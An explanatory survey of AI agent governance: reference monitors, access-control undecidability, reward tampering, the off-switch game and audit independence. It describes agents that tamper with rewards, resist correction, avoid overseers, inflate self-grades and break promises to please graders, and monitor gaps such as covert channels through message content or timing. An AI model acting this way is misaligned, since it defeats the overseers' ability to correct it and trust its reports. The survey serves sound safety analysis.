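*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* goes further and gives all decisions to one component, which has the agent's plan, the session history and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. The four controls beneath it only carry out its decisions and report back. The main argument for this design is that separate controls may each approve an action on partial information. For example, an identity system may recognise only the last agent in the chain, although that agent should have no more authority than each earlier member could pass on.

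The architecture's central guarantee is that no action takes place unless the decision component has approved it and every relevant control has applied the decision. This mostly restates the design's rule to block an action when a control fails. The design weakens the guarantee for low-stakes actions by letting slower controls finish after the action has begun. If one of them then fails, the system tries to undo the action, but some actions, such as the sent email, cannot be undone. The guarantees rest on informal argument rather than formal proof, and the threat model assumes that nobody has compromised the decision component. That assumption is a large one because all four controls would carry out a compromised component's instructions.

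The paper also argues that five parts are necessary, because removing any one leaves some threat unaddressed. This supports having all five functions but doesn't rule out a single component that performs two of them.

### Better visibility or better protection

Choosing where to run an intrusion detection system, which looks for signs of an attack, involves a compromise between how much it can observe and how hard it is to attack. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) compared two usual locations in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. A detector on the monitored machine has an excellent view of the software there, but an attacker who takes over the machine can also attack the detector. A detector on the network is harder to attack, but it has a poor view of what happens inside the machine, so attackers can evade it more easily.

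Garfinkel and Rosenblum ran the monitored system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that another program controls. That program, the virtual machine monitor, sits between the system's software and the real hardware. It can inspect the system's whole state and control every interaction with the hardware. They put the detector outside the monitored system, and their prototype, Livewire, detected real attacks with a set of simple policies.

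A detector outside the operating system has access to memory pages, processor registers and disk blocks. It must infer from these which programs are running and which files are open, facts that a detector on the inside could get from the operating system. If the outside detector's model of the operating system is wrong or out of date, its conclusions may be wrong too, however well protected it is.

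A monitor cannot always apply a rule from the deepest and best-protected position. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives another example of this, involving AI agents that test websites for security flaws. A client allows an agent to make only two types of web request, GET and HEAD, and only to the client's own sites. A check in the core of the operating system can block connections to other addresses, but web traffic is usually encrypted before it reaches that level, which hides the type of request. The check on request types therefore has to be in the agent's web tool, or in another program that handles the request before encryption.

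The purchasing agent's bank is in a similar position. The agent cannot tamper with the bank, which knows the amount and the payee but not whether a misleading web page led the agent to choose the supplier. The harness has that information, but the agent may be able to tamper with the harness.

### A guarantee that assumes nothing about the model

David and colleagues also prove that an agent under their monitor cannot violate its contract whatever the language model does, even if the model has been compromised by prompt injection or is trying to break the rules.

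A contract in their sense is a precise list of limits. The monitor allows an action only if it passes five tests, which depend on the actions allowed so far:

1. The target is within the agreed scope.
2. The action is of an allowed type.
3. No rule forbids the action.
4. The action's cost, added to the cost of all earlier actions, stays within each budget.
5. Any declared disclosure of data goes to an approved recipient.

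In the example, the client also limits the agent to 10,000 requests and requires reports to go only to its own dashboard. The agent requests a permitted page, and the site's reply redirects it to another domain. The monitor allows the original request and refuses the one that follows the redirect.

The proof is a short induction. An empty record satisfies the contract, since it contains no actions. Suppose the record satisfies the contract so far, and the agent proposes another action. If the monitor refuses, the record does not change. If the monitor allows the action, the action has passed all five tests, so the longer record satisfies the contract too. The record therefore satisfies the contract after any number of proposals. David and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

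The theorem follows almost entirely from the definitions. A record satisfies a contract if each action passed the tests when it occurred, and the monitor adds an action only if it passes them. The model's intentions don't affect the result because they appear in neither definition. The assumptions, which the paper states explicitly, are more substantive. Every relevant action must reach the monitor before it takes effect, and the software must describe each action correctly and declare each disclosure that the contract is supposed to limit. If an agent installs a tool that bypasses the monitor, the theorem no longer applies.

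In another theorem, David and colleagues state that a monitor can enforce a rule by blocking actions if and only if the rule depends only on what the monitor observes and its violations show in a finite record. The proof assumes both directions of this equivalence, so the theorem adds nothing to them. They call it a schema and note that anyone who applies it must prove the two directions separately.

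This work is still useful to an engineer because it reduces the vague question of whether the agent is safe to three things to inspect: the monitor, the interception points and the contract. It also identifies what the guarantee does not cover. The monitor does not examine the content of allowed messages, so the agent could hide confidential data in them. The monitor has no rule about timing either, so the agent could signal through the delays between its actions.

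### What Rice's theorem does and does not exclude

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes a more sweeping argument. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Always complying with a policy is such a property. McCann concludes that nobody can reliably govern an AI system's actions by analysing its behaviour, because every method will miss some violations, block some legitimate behaviour, or both.

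The conclusion holds for judging programs in advance. David and colleagues prove a version of it using a tool that simulates another program and attempts a forbidden action only if that program stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether such tools were harmless could also determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. An inspector can still reject every tool that might be harmful, but will also reject some harmless ones.

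McCann extends the argument to monitors that work during a run, arguing that they cannot generally determine whether a program's next action will violate a policy. This confuses predicting an action with checking one that has been requested. A monitor might have to analyse the purchasing agent's entire program to predict its next payment, but Rice's theorem does not prevent it from checking a payment the agent has already requested, because the check needs only the request, the limit and the total so far.

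McCann's remedy relies on the same distinction. Programs may compute anything, but they cannot act directly. They produce directives, which are structured requests such as "send this email to this address", and a single boundary checks each directive before carrying it out. McCann calls a system "coterminous" if every action it can express passes through such a boundary and it can still perform all the computations it is meant for. Since this definition excludes ungoverned actions, the engineer must show that a real system meets it. The machine-checked safety proofs in a companion paper assume that programs can act only through directives. McCann reports separate work to enforce that assumption by compiling programs to a restricted format.

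The boundary can always reach a decision because it only has to decide a narrower question, such as whether the agent has permission to email a certain address. It cannot tell from the form of the request whether the email's text reveals the firm's prices. McCann accepts that judging content needs other methods.

McCann also argues for combining enforcement and observation. If a separate monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of n independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. However, an agent's actions are rarely independent. An agent that makes 1,000 payments through one monitored service never escapes the monitor, while an attacker who finds an unmonitored route can use it every time. The calculation supports complete coverage, but it doesn't by itself support combining enforcement and observation,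 because separate monitors could together cover every route and a single boundary could still miss some.

McCann also argues that a record the boundary produces as it acts cannot diverge from what happened, as a separate log can. The boundary is the best source for what it decided. But if it approves a payment and the bank then rejects it, the boundary's record of the approval does not show that the payment failed. The firm would discover this by comparing the record with its bank statement, which is useful because someone else produced it.

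### A theorem that four layers cannot be merged

*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Fernandez, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a system governing many agents needs at least four layers. One layer makes each decision and the resulting change of state a single step. Another applies limits based on each agent's history, a third looks for gradual changes in an agent's behaviour, and a fourth divides access among competing agents. The paper's theorem covers four guarantees: indivisible decisions, detection of changed behaviour, fair shares for the parties who control the agents, and resistance to parties who create extra agents to gain a larger share.

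The proof removes each layer in turn and shows that a guarantee fails. But the guarantees are defined in terms of what the layers do. Detection of changed behaviour, for instance, is defined as having the estimate that the behaviour layer produces, so it fails when that layer is removed. The proof also covers only subsets of the four original layers, not a new layer that does all four jobs.

The assumption of finite memory does not rule out a single layer that performs all four functions, because one program could store all four states in finite memory. Fernandez separately assumes that the layers keep their states apart, which is the point in dispute. The theorem supports the need for four functions but does not establish how many layers should contain them.

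Fernandez's own tests raise a doubt about the layer for indivisible decisions. Removing it had almost no effect in 160 simulated trials of eight combinations. The results table gives the combination without this layer a 95% success rate on the corresponding guarantee, but according to the text it passed all four guarantees. Fernandez explains that the history layer made the same decisions under the test conditions and that the theorem is about structure.

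The result about creating extra agents is more informative. If the system gives every agent an equal share regardless of who controls it, a party with m of the N agents receives m/N of the total. In one simulation, a party with 8 of 12 agents received two-thirds of the approvals, twice its fair share. When the system counted usage by party, the share fell to one-third. This is simple arithmetic, but it shows, as the purchasing agent's second account did, that limits on individual agents are not enough. Someone also has to keep a total for each party and know which agents belong to it.

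### Which functions belong together

A check should run where the facts it needs are kept. A budget check needs the limit and the running total, as the example of two simultaneous purchases showed. The rule about the price list depends on whether the agent has read it. The file server and the mail server can remain separate, but both must use the same up-to-date record of that fact. If the file server took a second to report the reading, the agent could send its email before the report arrived. Totals for each party also need a shared count, wherever the agents run.

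Enforcement can be spread out, because it has to happen at the places where someone can still stop or hold an action. A central decision component is worth its risks only for rules that involve several of those places. It should contain little beyond those rules, since an error in it affects every control that relies on it.

Separate controls also need common definitions. David and colleagues prove that a run that satisfies a combination of two contracts satisfies each of them, but only if both contracts measure costs and disclosures in the same way. Suppose the firm's harness and the bank both set a $500 limit, but the harness excludes delivery charges and the bank counts the full payment. A $490 order with a $20 delivery charge would pass in the harness and fail at the bank.

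Observation benefits most from being done in more than one place. A recorder close to the agent can capture the web pages it read and the tools it called, which an outsider could only infer. A recorder at the bank or the mail server captures less, but the agent cannot rewrite its record, so the firm can use that record to test the fuller one. If the firm uses the fuller record to make decisions as well as to investigate afterwards, anyone who can falsify it can also influence those decisions, so the recorder close to the agent needs the same protection as the check itself.

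## Theory of systems that can change their own controls

A monitor can only apply the permissions in its access matrix, and on a working computer these change constantly. People change the matrix whenever they install a program or create or share a file. A purchasing agent that cannot write to the matrix directly may still be able to change it by issuing an ordinary command.

### Commands that edit the matrix

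*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models such commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells of the matrix. If they all are, the command carries out its operations, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In one example, any program may create a file and become its owner. The owner may then let other programs read, write or execute the file, but cannot pass on ownership.

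Suppose the firm's computer has a looser rule that lets an owner make another program a co-owner. The table tracks everyone's rights to the file containing the $500 spending limit.

| Step | Firm's owner | Bookkeeping program | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | own | read | read |
| 1. The firm's owner makes the bookkeeping program a co-owner | own | own, read | read |
| 2. The bookkeeping program makes the agent a co-owner | own | own, read | own, read |
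| 3. The agent gives itself the right to write | own | own, read | own, read, write |

Every command met its conditions, so a perfect reference monitor would have allowed all three. The agent can now change $500 to $5,000, although the firm's owner never gave it that permission.

Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right when it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. Most leaks are harmless, since sharing a file requires one. Before step 1, the firm's owner needs to know whether making the bookkeeping program a co-owner could eventually let the agent write to the limit. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking this, because those subjects could grant the right but presumably won't. A firm that runs its agent under the owner's account can't do this, because the agent then has all the owner's rights.

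### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a right can ever leak.

Their proof uses a set of permissions to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. A cell containing the symbol X has the right X over itself, and the cell the machine is reading also has a right named after the machine's current state. Each cell owns the next, which records their order. For every move the machine can make, a command deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine runs past the last cell, a command creates another subject. The right named after the machine's final state can therefore leak only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could predict every leak would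 also solve the halting problem.

A single fixed set of commands is enough for this result, because one Turing machine can imitate all the others. The question is also undecidable when the system is forbidden to delete anything, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University lecture.

The 1976 definition of a leak is broader than the firm's question because it covers a right to any object. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) defines narrower versions, including whether one particular subject can gain one particular right to one particular object, and proves that this version is undecidable too. But it gives a small system in which the answer is easy. Alice owns a file, and a program can grant the right to read a file only if it owns the file and can already read it. Nobody starts with the right to read, so nobody can obtain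 it.

A general test for leaks does exist for some restricted systems, such as those in which each command performs only one operation. In these systems, the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak has a maximum length that depends on the size of the system, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. The co-ownership rule above fits this restriction. Tripunitara and Li found and repaired an error in the original proof, which assumed that deletions could never matter. Harrison and colleagues considered single-operation systems unrealistic because no one command could both create a file and give it an owner.

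The question is also decidable for a system that cannot create anything new, because its matrix has only finitely many possible states. The table above has three cells in each row, and each cell may contain any combination of three rights, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible states. A computer could check them all, but with ten programs and 100 files, the number of states has more than 900 digits. Harrison and colleagues showed that this restricted problem probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

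According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more practical exception in the same year, a specific system whose safety can be tested in time proportional to its size. An engineer can therefore choose rules whose consequences are easy to check. The theorem rules out a test that works for every system, but Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove individual systems safe.

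### Discretionary and mandatory access control

Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets rules that owners and their programs cannot override.

To rule out the leak in advance under discretionary control, the firm would have had to consider what every owner, and every program acting for an owner, might do. Under mandatory control, it could set one rule forbidding the purchasing agent to write to the spending limit. Steps 1 and 2 could still happen, but the system would refuse any attempt by the agent to change the file. To confirm this, the firm would need to check the rule, the agent's identity and the list of people who can change the rule, rather than every sequence of commands.

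Discretionary control can also fail even when nobody gains a right to the protected file. An agent that is allowed to read the firm's confidential price list can copy the prices into a new file and, as that file's owner, let anyone read it. A mandatory rule can prevent this by attaching the restriction to the information, so that any file the agent writes after reading the price list carries the same restriction.

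The undecidability theorem applies to any sufficiently flexible set of commands, and the commands that administrators use to change mandatory rules could be flexible enough. The theorem therefore does not by itself prove that mandatory control is better. Mandatory control has an advantage when the important rules are simple and the governed system cannot reach the commands that change them, but staff have to ask an administrator whenever a rule blocks legitimate work.

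### Agents that can alter their own inputs

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but not whether it would gain anything by changing its controls. Theorists have mostly studied this question for reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to act in ways that increase it.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. All the agent's observations pass through the box, and the agent can program the box to change them. They considered idealised agents with unlimited computing power, including one that maximises reward. Because the reward is part of what this agent observes, it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

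The agent may be unsure whether it has such a box. Let P be its estimate of the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has a box and doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most Pr + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and possibly at a lower P. If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

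Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a fixed goal and an agent that tries to predict its observations would also use the box, because each could feed itself the observations that satisfy its aim. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently, since it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the world modify the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. It can already give itself the maximum reward, so the only remaining threat is being replaced by a program that doesn't. This would give the agent a reason to resist anyone trying to correct it. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and no real agent has the unlimited computing power they assume.

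### When tampering pays

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the program that calculates the reward and giving that program false information. If the purchasing agent earned reward for orders that arrived on time, it could edit the scoring program or enter false delivery dates.

They analyse both with a causal influence diagram, which uses squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Arrows show what can affect what. A diagram for the purchasing agent would contain three routes to the reward:

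- action → orders that arrive on time → reward
- action → scoring program → reward
- action → delivery records → reward

The firm wants the agent to use only the route through real orders. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. If no route runs from the agent's actions through the scoring program to the reward, the agent cannot gain by changing that program. If there is a route, the agent might gain, but it would not if the program already gave full marks for everything.

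Their main example is a simulated robot that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, so each diamond should earn +1 and each rock −1. The robot starts with these values reversed, and the user corrects them if the robot passes by. The robot can also change the values itself by standing on certain squares. With one diamond and two rocks, a robot that accepts the correction can earn at most 1 at each step. If it instead sets both values to +1 and collects everything, it earns 3, so a standard reward-maximising agent will tamper with the values, even though the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by the user's standard.

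*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives exact conditions under which an agent earns more by wireheading, or manipulating the measurement of its reward, than by working honestly. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, tampering always earns 1, and honest work earns on average no more than some lower number, such as 0.8. Tampering then gains at least 0.2 at the current step. Honest work cannot make up the difference later, because an agent that tampers receives the maximum at every later step too. The proof assumes that the agent can always tamper and never loses anything by doing so. The firm could remove the first condition by putting the scoring program beyond the agent's reach, and the second by having someone else check the scores and stop an agent that had changed them.

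Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three arrangements. In the first, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answers, but its grades had no effect. In the third, the model's grade was its reward. When Llama summarised news articles under the third arrangement, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was external.

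On the summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so removing the incentive eliminated only part of the inflation. A firm that relied on such grades to track performance would be misled even if the model gained nothing from inflating them. The experiment used small models that could tamper just by writing a higher number, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would break into a protected scoring program.

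### Designing agents with no reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues describe several ways to design an agent so that it gains nothing by tampering. Four concern changes to the reward function, and one concerns false inputs.

| How the agent judges a plan | What happens in the rocks and diamonds example | What the design relies on |
|---|---|---|
| By its current reward function, while planning for the effects of later changes to it | It avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks | The reward function has no direct effect on the world and reveals nothing about it |
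| By its current reward function, as if it would never change | It lets the user correct it and collects diamonds | The reward function has no direct effect on the world |
| By its best estimate of what the user wants, using feedback as evidence | It goes to the user to learn the goal, then collects diamonds | The designer has correctly described how feedback relates to the user's goal |
| By the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless plan | It predicts the correction and collects diamonds | The agent can predict what would have happened |
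| By its overall beliefs about the world, instead of its latest observation | It can earn reward for real diamonds and gain nothing from fake ones | The reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly |

The design in the first row has no reason to give itself an easier goal, but it protects its existing goal even when that goal is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies similar reasoning to human oversight. If people's power to stop an agent could keep it from reaching its goal, the agent has an incentive to change how they use that power. An agent can therefore have a reason to alter its controls even if it doesn't care about reward.

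An agent that values learning what the user wants may seek that information by unwelcome means, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of forcefully interrogating the user. It may also dismiss a genuine correction if its assumptions about feedback are wrong. The last design, which Hibbard proposed, needs an accurate model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges this but argues that an agent with a bad model would have simpler and more serious failures anyway.

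All of these remedies require the designer to choose what the agent optimises. A designer can do that in a simulated grid, but a company that trains a large language model chooses only the training process and then has to find out what the model has learned.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot can take an action without asking, propose the action and let a human decide, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

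Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a bulk order that is worth +10 to the firm with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Placing it without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An overseer who never makes mistakes would approve the order if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so asking has a higher expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the order is good or bad. The expected value of asking becomes:

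0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only when e is below one third. With a 10% error rate, asking is worth 6.8, but at 50% it is worth 2, so the agent does better by avoiding the overseer.

The more confident the agent is that the order is good, the less incentive it has to ask the overseer. If it thinks the order is good with probability 0.99, placing it directly is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the agent will avoid the overseer if the overseer's error rate e is above 2%. This is true even if the agent's confidence is mistaken, so an agent that is wrongly certain has the least reason to let anyone correct it.

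Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also considered a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

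Here U is the action's true value, and π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with that value. E is the average over the agent's beliefs, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has the most reason to defer when it is unsure and the human's decisions depend strongly on the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

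A designer cannot solve the problem by making the agent extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could learn what it needed from another source, it might disable the switch, investigate and decide for itself.

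The result changes if the agent cannot bypass the overseer. It can then only ask or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0, so it asks as long as e is below two thirds. With an error rate of 50%, asking has an expected value of 2. The agent would prefer to place the order directly, for an expected value of 4, but it cannot. An independent control works even when the agent would rather avoid it, although the overseer's mistakes still hurt the firm.

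### Whether trained models pursue reward

The theory of reward tampering describes agents that choose their actions to get reward. Turner objected in 2022 that a model trained with reward need not be such an agent. During training, reward changes the model so that the behaviour that led to it becomes more likely. A purchasing agent rewarded for punctual deliveries might simply learn to choose reliable suppliers. An agent whose goal was punctual delivery would have no reason to edit the scoring program, because doing so would not make deliveries more punctual.

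Reinforcement learning does not produce reward-seekers by definition. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward. But language models have usually read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any tendency they have to reason about them, though whether it does is an empirical question.

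Højmark and colleagues tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

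The late version was therefore much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader, which is strong evidence against assuming that trained models ignore reward. The test did not show that the model valued reward for its own sake, since it might have pleased the grader to serve another aim. The test also did not give the model a chance to alter the grader.

There is less evidence of models altering their own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to cheat. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The review treats this as weak positive evidence, because the training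 was artificial and ordinary training might not produce the same result.

### Access and motive

The results about permissions do not depend on what an agent is trying to do. If some sequence of allowed commands lets the purchasing agent write to its spending limit, the limit could change because the agent misunderstood an instruction, followed a prompt injection, or overwrote the file while tidying a folder. If no such sequence exists, the agent cannot gain permission to write to the limit.

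Predictions that an agent will look for a way to change its controls or resist correction depend on its aims, as does the prediction that an uncertain agent will leave its off switch alone. A firm can inspect an agent's permissions much more easily than its motives, so it makes sense to restrict access first.

An agent's motives still matter if the firm has failed to block every way of changing the controls. An agent that gains by raising its spending limit has a reason to search for an obscure flaw that an agent indifferent to the limit might never find. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, so they also try to remove the incentive to tamper with it.

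An agent can also influence its controls through its human overseer, which file permissions do not prevent. Suppose the overseer of the bulk order knows only what is in the agent's summary, and the agent wrongly believes that a bad supplier is reliable. The overseer will approve good and bad orders alike, and the expected value falls from 8 to 4, the same as with no overseer. This can happen without deception, although an agent seeking approval could cause it deliberately. To do better, the overseer needs information that the agent did not supply, such as the supplier's credit record.

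## Theory of independent auditors and trustworthy records

A supplier's credit record helps an overseer because the purchasing agent did not write it. Auditors look for evidence like this when they examine a firm's accounts. Accountants have long had rules about who may make a record, who may check it and who may report the result.

Those rules separate two jobs that a reference monitor combines. A monitor decides whether to allow an action and usually records the decision. The record is good evidence of what the monitor allowed, but not of whether it should have allowed it. For example, the log of the harness that ignored delivery charges would show the $490 order as within the limit. If the programmer who wrote the check also reviews the log, they will probably overlook the delivery charge again, and if they do notice it, they have to report their own mistake.

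In accounting, a self-review threat is the danger that people will not properly evaluate work that they or their colleagues did. Whoever enforces a rule should therefore not be the only one to report on how well the enforcement works.

### Bookkeeping rules for software

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single person or program may both carry out an action and approve or record it. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, used purchasing as an example, with four different people ordering the goods, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who did all four jobs could invent a supplier and pay it for goods that never arrived. When four people do them, a payment without a recorded delivery will stand out unless they conspire. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after it let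 one trader control both trading and the recording of trades.

Clark was a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson worked for the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected the commercial need for accurate data. The paper prompted a meeting that October. According to the resulting NIST publication, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their policy rested on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions". A well-formed transaction changes data only in ways that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a $300 payment must reduce cash by $300 and increase another account by the same amount.

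Clark and Wilson turned these practices into rules that a computer could enforce and rules that people had to certify. The computer lets users change important data only through approved programs, and it keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. For the purchasing agent's firm, the list might be:

| User | Program | Data the program may change |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent** | Create order | Orders |
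| **Warehouse clerk** | Record delivery | Deliveries |
| **Bookkeeper** | Record invoice | Invoices |
| **Firm's owner** | Authorise payment | Payments |

Unlike an access matrix, Clark and Wilson's list specifies which program each user may run on which data, so the bookkeeper can add an invoice but cannot change an old one in a text editor. Every approved program must log enough information for someone to reconstruct what it did, and programs can add to the log but not erase it. A program that accepts outside input, such as an order typed by the agent, must turn it into valid data or reject it.

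People have to certify that each program works properly and that the list divides the duties. Anyone who can certify a program, or change who may use it, must not be able to run it. This rule addresses the problem of editable controls, since the agent cannot add itself to the payment row. It also prevents the owner, who authorises payments, from maintaining that row, and a small firm may not have enough people to separate these roles.

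A fixed list can be too strict in another way. Two clerks could safely share the work if each authorised only payments that the other had prepared, but the computer would then have to check who had prepared each payment. Nash and Poland gave an example of a similar, changing division of duties that the Orange Book's mechanisms alone could not implement. They also described a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions and separated duties, yet broke Clark and Wilson's rules. The rules are therefore one good way to protect records, but other designs can also work.

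Segregation of duties also assumes that the parties are unlikely to fail together. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random for each task, so that a conspirator could not count on getting a particular partner. If the firm replaced all four employees with copies of one language model, random selection would achieve little, because a misleading invoice that fooled one copy would probably fool the others.

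### Finding a breach and reporting it

An auditor can fail by missing a problem or by keeping quiet about it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, combined the two in a definition that is still among the most cited in the field. Audit quality is the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it:

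quality = P(discovers the breach) × P(reports it, if discovered)

With some invented figures, an expert who depends on the client can do worse than a less expert auditor who does not:

| Auditor | Discovers the breach | Reports it, if discovered | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert but dependent** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| **Less expert but independent** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

An independent auditor is not always better than an expert one. The expert would score higher if the expert's chance of reporting a breach rose above 0.675, or if the independent auditor's chance of discovering one fell below about 0.44. The definition also ignores false alarms, so an auditor who reported a breach at every firm would score perfectly. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, sets it beside DeFond and Zhang's broader definition, "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality",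 which is harder to quantify.

DeAngelo also had a theory of why auditors become dependent on their clients. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain and criticise it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. The theory assumes that an auditor learns about a client over time, which makes later audits cheaper to perform. Suppose an audit costs the auditor $100,000 in the first year and $80,000 in the second, after which the client closes. In the second year the auditor can still charge $100,000, because a newcomer would have to spend that much. Auditors compete for this future profit of $20,000 by bidding only $80,000 for the first year. The winner therefore loses $20,000 in the first year and recovers it only if the client stays, so the client can threaten to leave when the auditor finds something embarrassing.

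A large audit firm has more to lose from giving in to a client. If it has 100 clients worth $20,000 each and would lose the other 99 in a scandal, it risks $1,980,000 to keep $20,000. Keeping quiet therefore loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above about 1%. For a firm with five such clients, the threshold is 25%. DeAngelo concluded that larger firms would be more independent.

The argument depends on auditing having a significant learning curve, and Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that it does. They also found the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague. The reputation part of the theory has some support, since *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors reported more conservatively on their larger clients.

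### Collusion, and the case for closeness

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) models a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who may obtain evidence about the agent. The supervisor can make a deal with the agent and can hide the evidence, but cannot forge it.

In a simplified version, an order costs a supplier either $70,000 or $100,000 to fill, and only the supplier knows which. The buyer pays $100,000 unless the supervisor produces proof of the lower cost. The supplier gains $30,000 if the proof stays hidden, so it would pay the supervisor up to that amount to hide it. The buyer can prevent this by offering the supervisor a larger reward for the proof, but that would use up everything the proof saves.

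The buyer does better if side deals are difficult. If secrecy and the risk of being caught make each dollar of a bribe worth only 60 cents to the supervisor, a $30,000 bribe is worth $18,000. A reward slightly above $18,000 then keeps the supervisor honest, and the buyer saves almost $12,000. Rotating supervisors or hiring them from another company makes side deals harder, so it can pay for itself even if every supervisor would take a large enough bribe. The bribe could also be something other than cash, such as next year's audit contract.

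Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organisation. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguished paying a supervisor to misreport findings from paying the supervisor to stop looking. This complicates DeAngelo's formula, because dependence can reduce the chance of discovery as well as the chance of reporting. The expert in the table has a 0.8 chance of finding breaches, but that chance might soon fall if finding them only caused the expert trouble.

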